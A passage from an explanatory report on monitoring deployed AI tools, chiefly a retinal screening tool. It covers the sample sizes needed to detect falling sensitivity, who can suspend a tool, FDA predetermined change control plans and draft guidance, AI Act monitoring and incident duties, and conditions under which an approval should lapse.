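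Here 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. At 2% prevalence, the network would have to give the reference test to about 12,600 people, almost a year's worth of screening patients. Detecting the same fall in a group that makes up a tenth of patients would require ten times as many. Yet *Emerging algorithmic bias* explains that gaps between groups can also drift, so an overall figure is not enough.

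The table shows what happens to these 12,600 people if specificity stays at 90%.

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 85% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease whom the tool flags | 227 | 214 |
| People without it whom the tool flags | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| People with the disease whom the tool misses | 25 | 38 |

Clinics that check only flagged people can measure only the values in the first three rows, which hardly change. The 13 missing detections could also mean that slightly fewer patients had the disease. Clinics can measure the value in the last row only if they also check unflagged people.

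A small random sample can detect a large fall in sensitivity but will probably miss a small one. Suppose the network checks 600 unflagged people and raises the alarm if at least 4 have the disease. The chance of an alarm is about 79% if sensitivity has fallen to 60%, but only about 15% if it has fallen to 85%. To detect the smaller fall from unflagged people alone, the network would have to check about 12,700 of them. It can therefore use a small sample to guard against serious failure, but not to prove that sensitivity is still 90%.

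### Who can suspend the system

A monitoring alert is useless if nobody has the authority to act on it. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* is an interview study of this problem in hospitals. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that many institutions use AI without a sustainable way to monitor it.

Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient safety organisation ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should decide who has this authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides this authority into three decisions: overriding the system at once, suspending it across a unit, and returning it to use. A clinic could let any nurse override a result, let the doctor in charge suspend the tool, and require a committee to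 approve its return. In a welfare agency, the person who can suspend a risk score should probably not be the manager responsible for its savings target.

The plan must also provide a substitute. If suspending the retinal tool means sending 250 people a week to specialists who can see only 50, managers will be reluctant to suspend it.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA submission. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead list planned changes in a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

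The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, and the August 2025 edition recommends the same three. The first describes each planned change. The second, the modification protocol, specifies the data, retraining methods, tests and acceptance criteria, and how users will learn of the change. The third assesses the benefits and risks.

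For the retinal tool, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on more photographs or add a second camera model. The manufacturer would test the new version on data kept separate from training and abandon the change if the new version failed the criteria. The 2024 text calls for comparisons with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing with the original stops small losses from adding up over successive updates, as they can over successive 510(k) clearances.

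A plan can't change the device's intended use, and changes to the approved indications are rarely suitable for one. The retinal tool's manufacturer could not use a plan to start detecting glaucoma. The FDA also wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. An unannounced update to another company's language model would be hard to describe that precisely in advance. If the manufacturer departs from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission.

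The FDA does not intend to re-review changes made under an authorised plan, so a hospital should ask for the test results with each update. It can also arrange its own test on a fixed set of cases. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* compared two versions of a commercial tool on 600 cases from a UK scheme that normally tests human readers. The AUROC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

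Retesting a system on a fixed set of older images is quick because the answers are already known, but it can't detect changes in a hospital's patients or equipment. In the Scottish case, such a test would have given the same result before and after the machines' update.

### The FDA's unfinished rules on monitoring

Change control plans cover deliberate changes to a device, but drift can occur without any. In September 2025 the FDA issued a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on how manufacturers and hospitals measure performance in use. It acknowledged that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked about metrics, data sources, what should trigger closer evaluation, how users affect performance, and the obstacles to monitoring. The request proposed no policy, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

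The lifecycle guidance is further along but still unfinished. The FDA (2025) published a draft in January 2025 and stated that it was not for implementation. The draft encourages manufacturers to plan how they will detect changes in performance, find their causes and correct them (Yoo and Bailey, 2025, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026 (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). In October 2026 it moved the guidance to the top list for fiscal 2027, according to Nick Paul Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

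According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has also told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after deployment. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in use. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the method, but gave no timetable. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports of AI errors (Mariah Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026).

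### Monitoring, incidents and modifications under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, under a plan that forms part of the technical file. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. For essay-marking and welfare-scoring systems, these duties will matter mainly from December 2027.

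Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting harm.

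Incident reports are a poor way to detect gradual decline. In the network of clinics, the fall to 85% would add 13 missed patients in almost a year. Each would look like one of the 25 expected misses, and the patients might not learn of the error until much later.

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes the provider specified in advance do not count, as with the FDA's plans. A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

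Under this definition, a change in the clinics' patients does not count as a modification of the system, so it does not require a new assessment. The provider must still correct a system that no longer meets the requirements, but it will know to do so only if monitoring reveals the problem.

### What monitoring can replace, and who bears the cost

Monitoring is necessary even after excellent tests, because no trial before sale could have tested Mia on machine software that did not yet exist, or a sepsis model on patients with a new virus. A longer trial would delay patients' access to a useful tool and would still end before the next change in equipment.

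But monitoring detects harm after people have suffered it. The 13 extra patients would have missed treatment before the network had even an 80% chance of noticing the decline. An agency can repay a wrongly stopped benefit, but it can't undo an eviction, and a patient's loss of sight may be permanent. The same objection applies to replacing earlier evidence with monitoring, as described in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI (2026).

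A small clinic that screens 20 people a week would need about 12 years to screen 12,600, and it may have nobody with the time or training to analyse the results. Pooling data across clinics can provide a large enough sample but can also hide a failure at one of them. If sensitivity falls to 50% at one of 40 equal-sized clinics and stays at 90% at the others, the pooled figure is still 89%.

Small clinics could sensibly monitor inputs, outputs and complaints, with software doing most of the counting. Providers could pay for pooled checks of outcomes, with an independent body choosing the sample and publishing the results. This would raise the price of the tool, but otherwise the most expensive part of monitoring would fall to small clinics, which are the least able to do it.

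### When a certificate should lapse

Legal approvals can outlast the evidence behind them. An FDA clearance has no expiry date, and neither does a provider's own declaration under the AI Act. Certificates from notified bodies under the Act last for up to five years for systems covered by product law and up to four for Annex III uses. A hospital, exam board or agency can set stricter conditions in its own approval or contract. Any of the following should end the approval for the affected use until someone supplies new evidence:

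| Change | Example | Evidence needed to restore approval |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier replaces the language model in a chatbot, outside any authorised change plan | Tests of the new version on unseen cases, including earlier failures |
| The population | Clinics begin screening people with cataracts, whom the approval excluded | A test with enough people from the new group |
| The use | A school uses marks from a practice tool to decide final grades | A new claim, with validation for that purpose and any legal assessment it requires |
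| The reference standard | Specialists adopt a new definition of the disease | A comparison of stored outputs with the new standard, or a new study if the records lack the necessary information |
| Monitoring | The clinics stop checking unflagged people | A fresh random sample, and a named person with the time and money to continue |

Small changes need not end an approval. If the average age of patients rises by a year, clinics can keep using the tool while they investigate. The approval should state in advance how large a change would end it, because a hospital that depends on a tool will be tempted to call every change minor.

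The condition on monitoring should apply even if nobody has noticed a problem, because problems would go unnoticed without checks on people the system did not flag. The approval could therefore set a date for each round of checks and lapse automatically if the results do not arrive by then.
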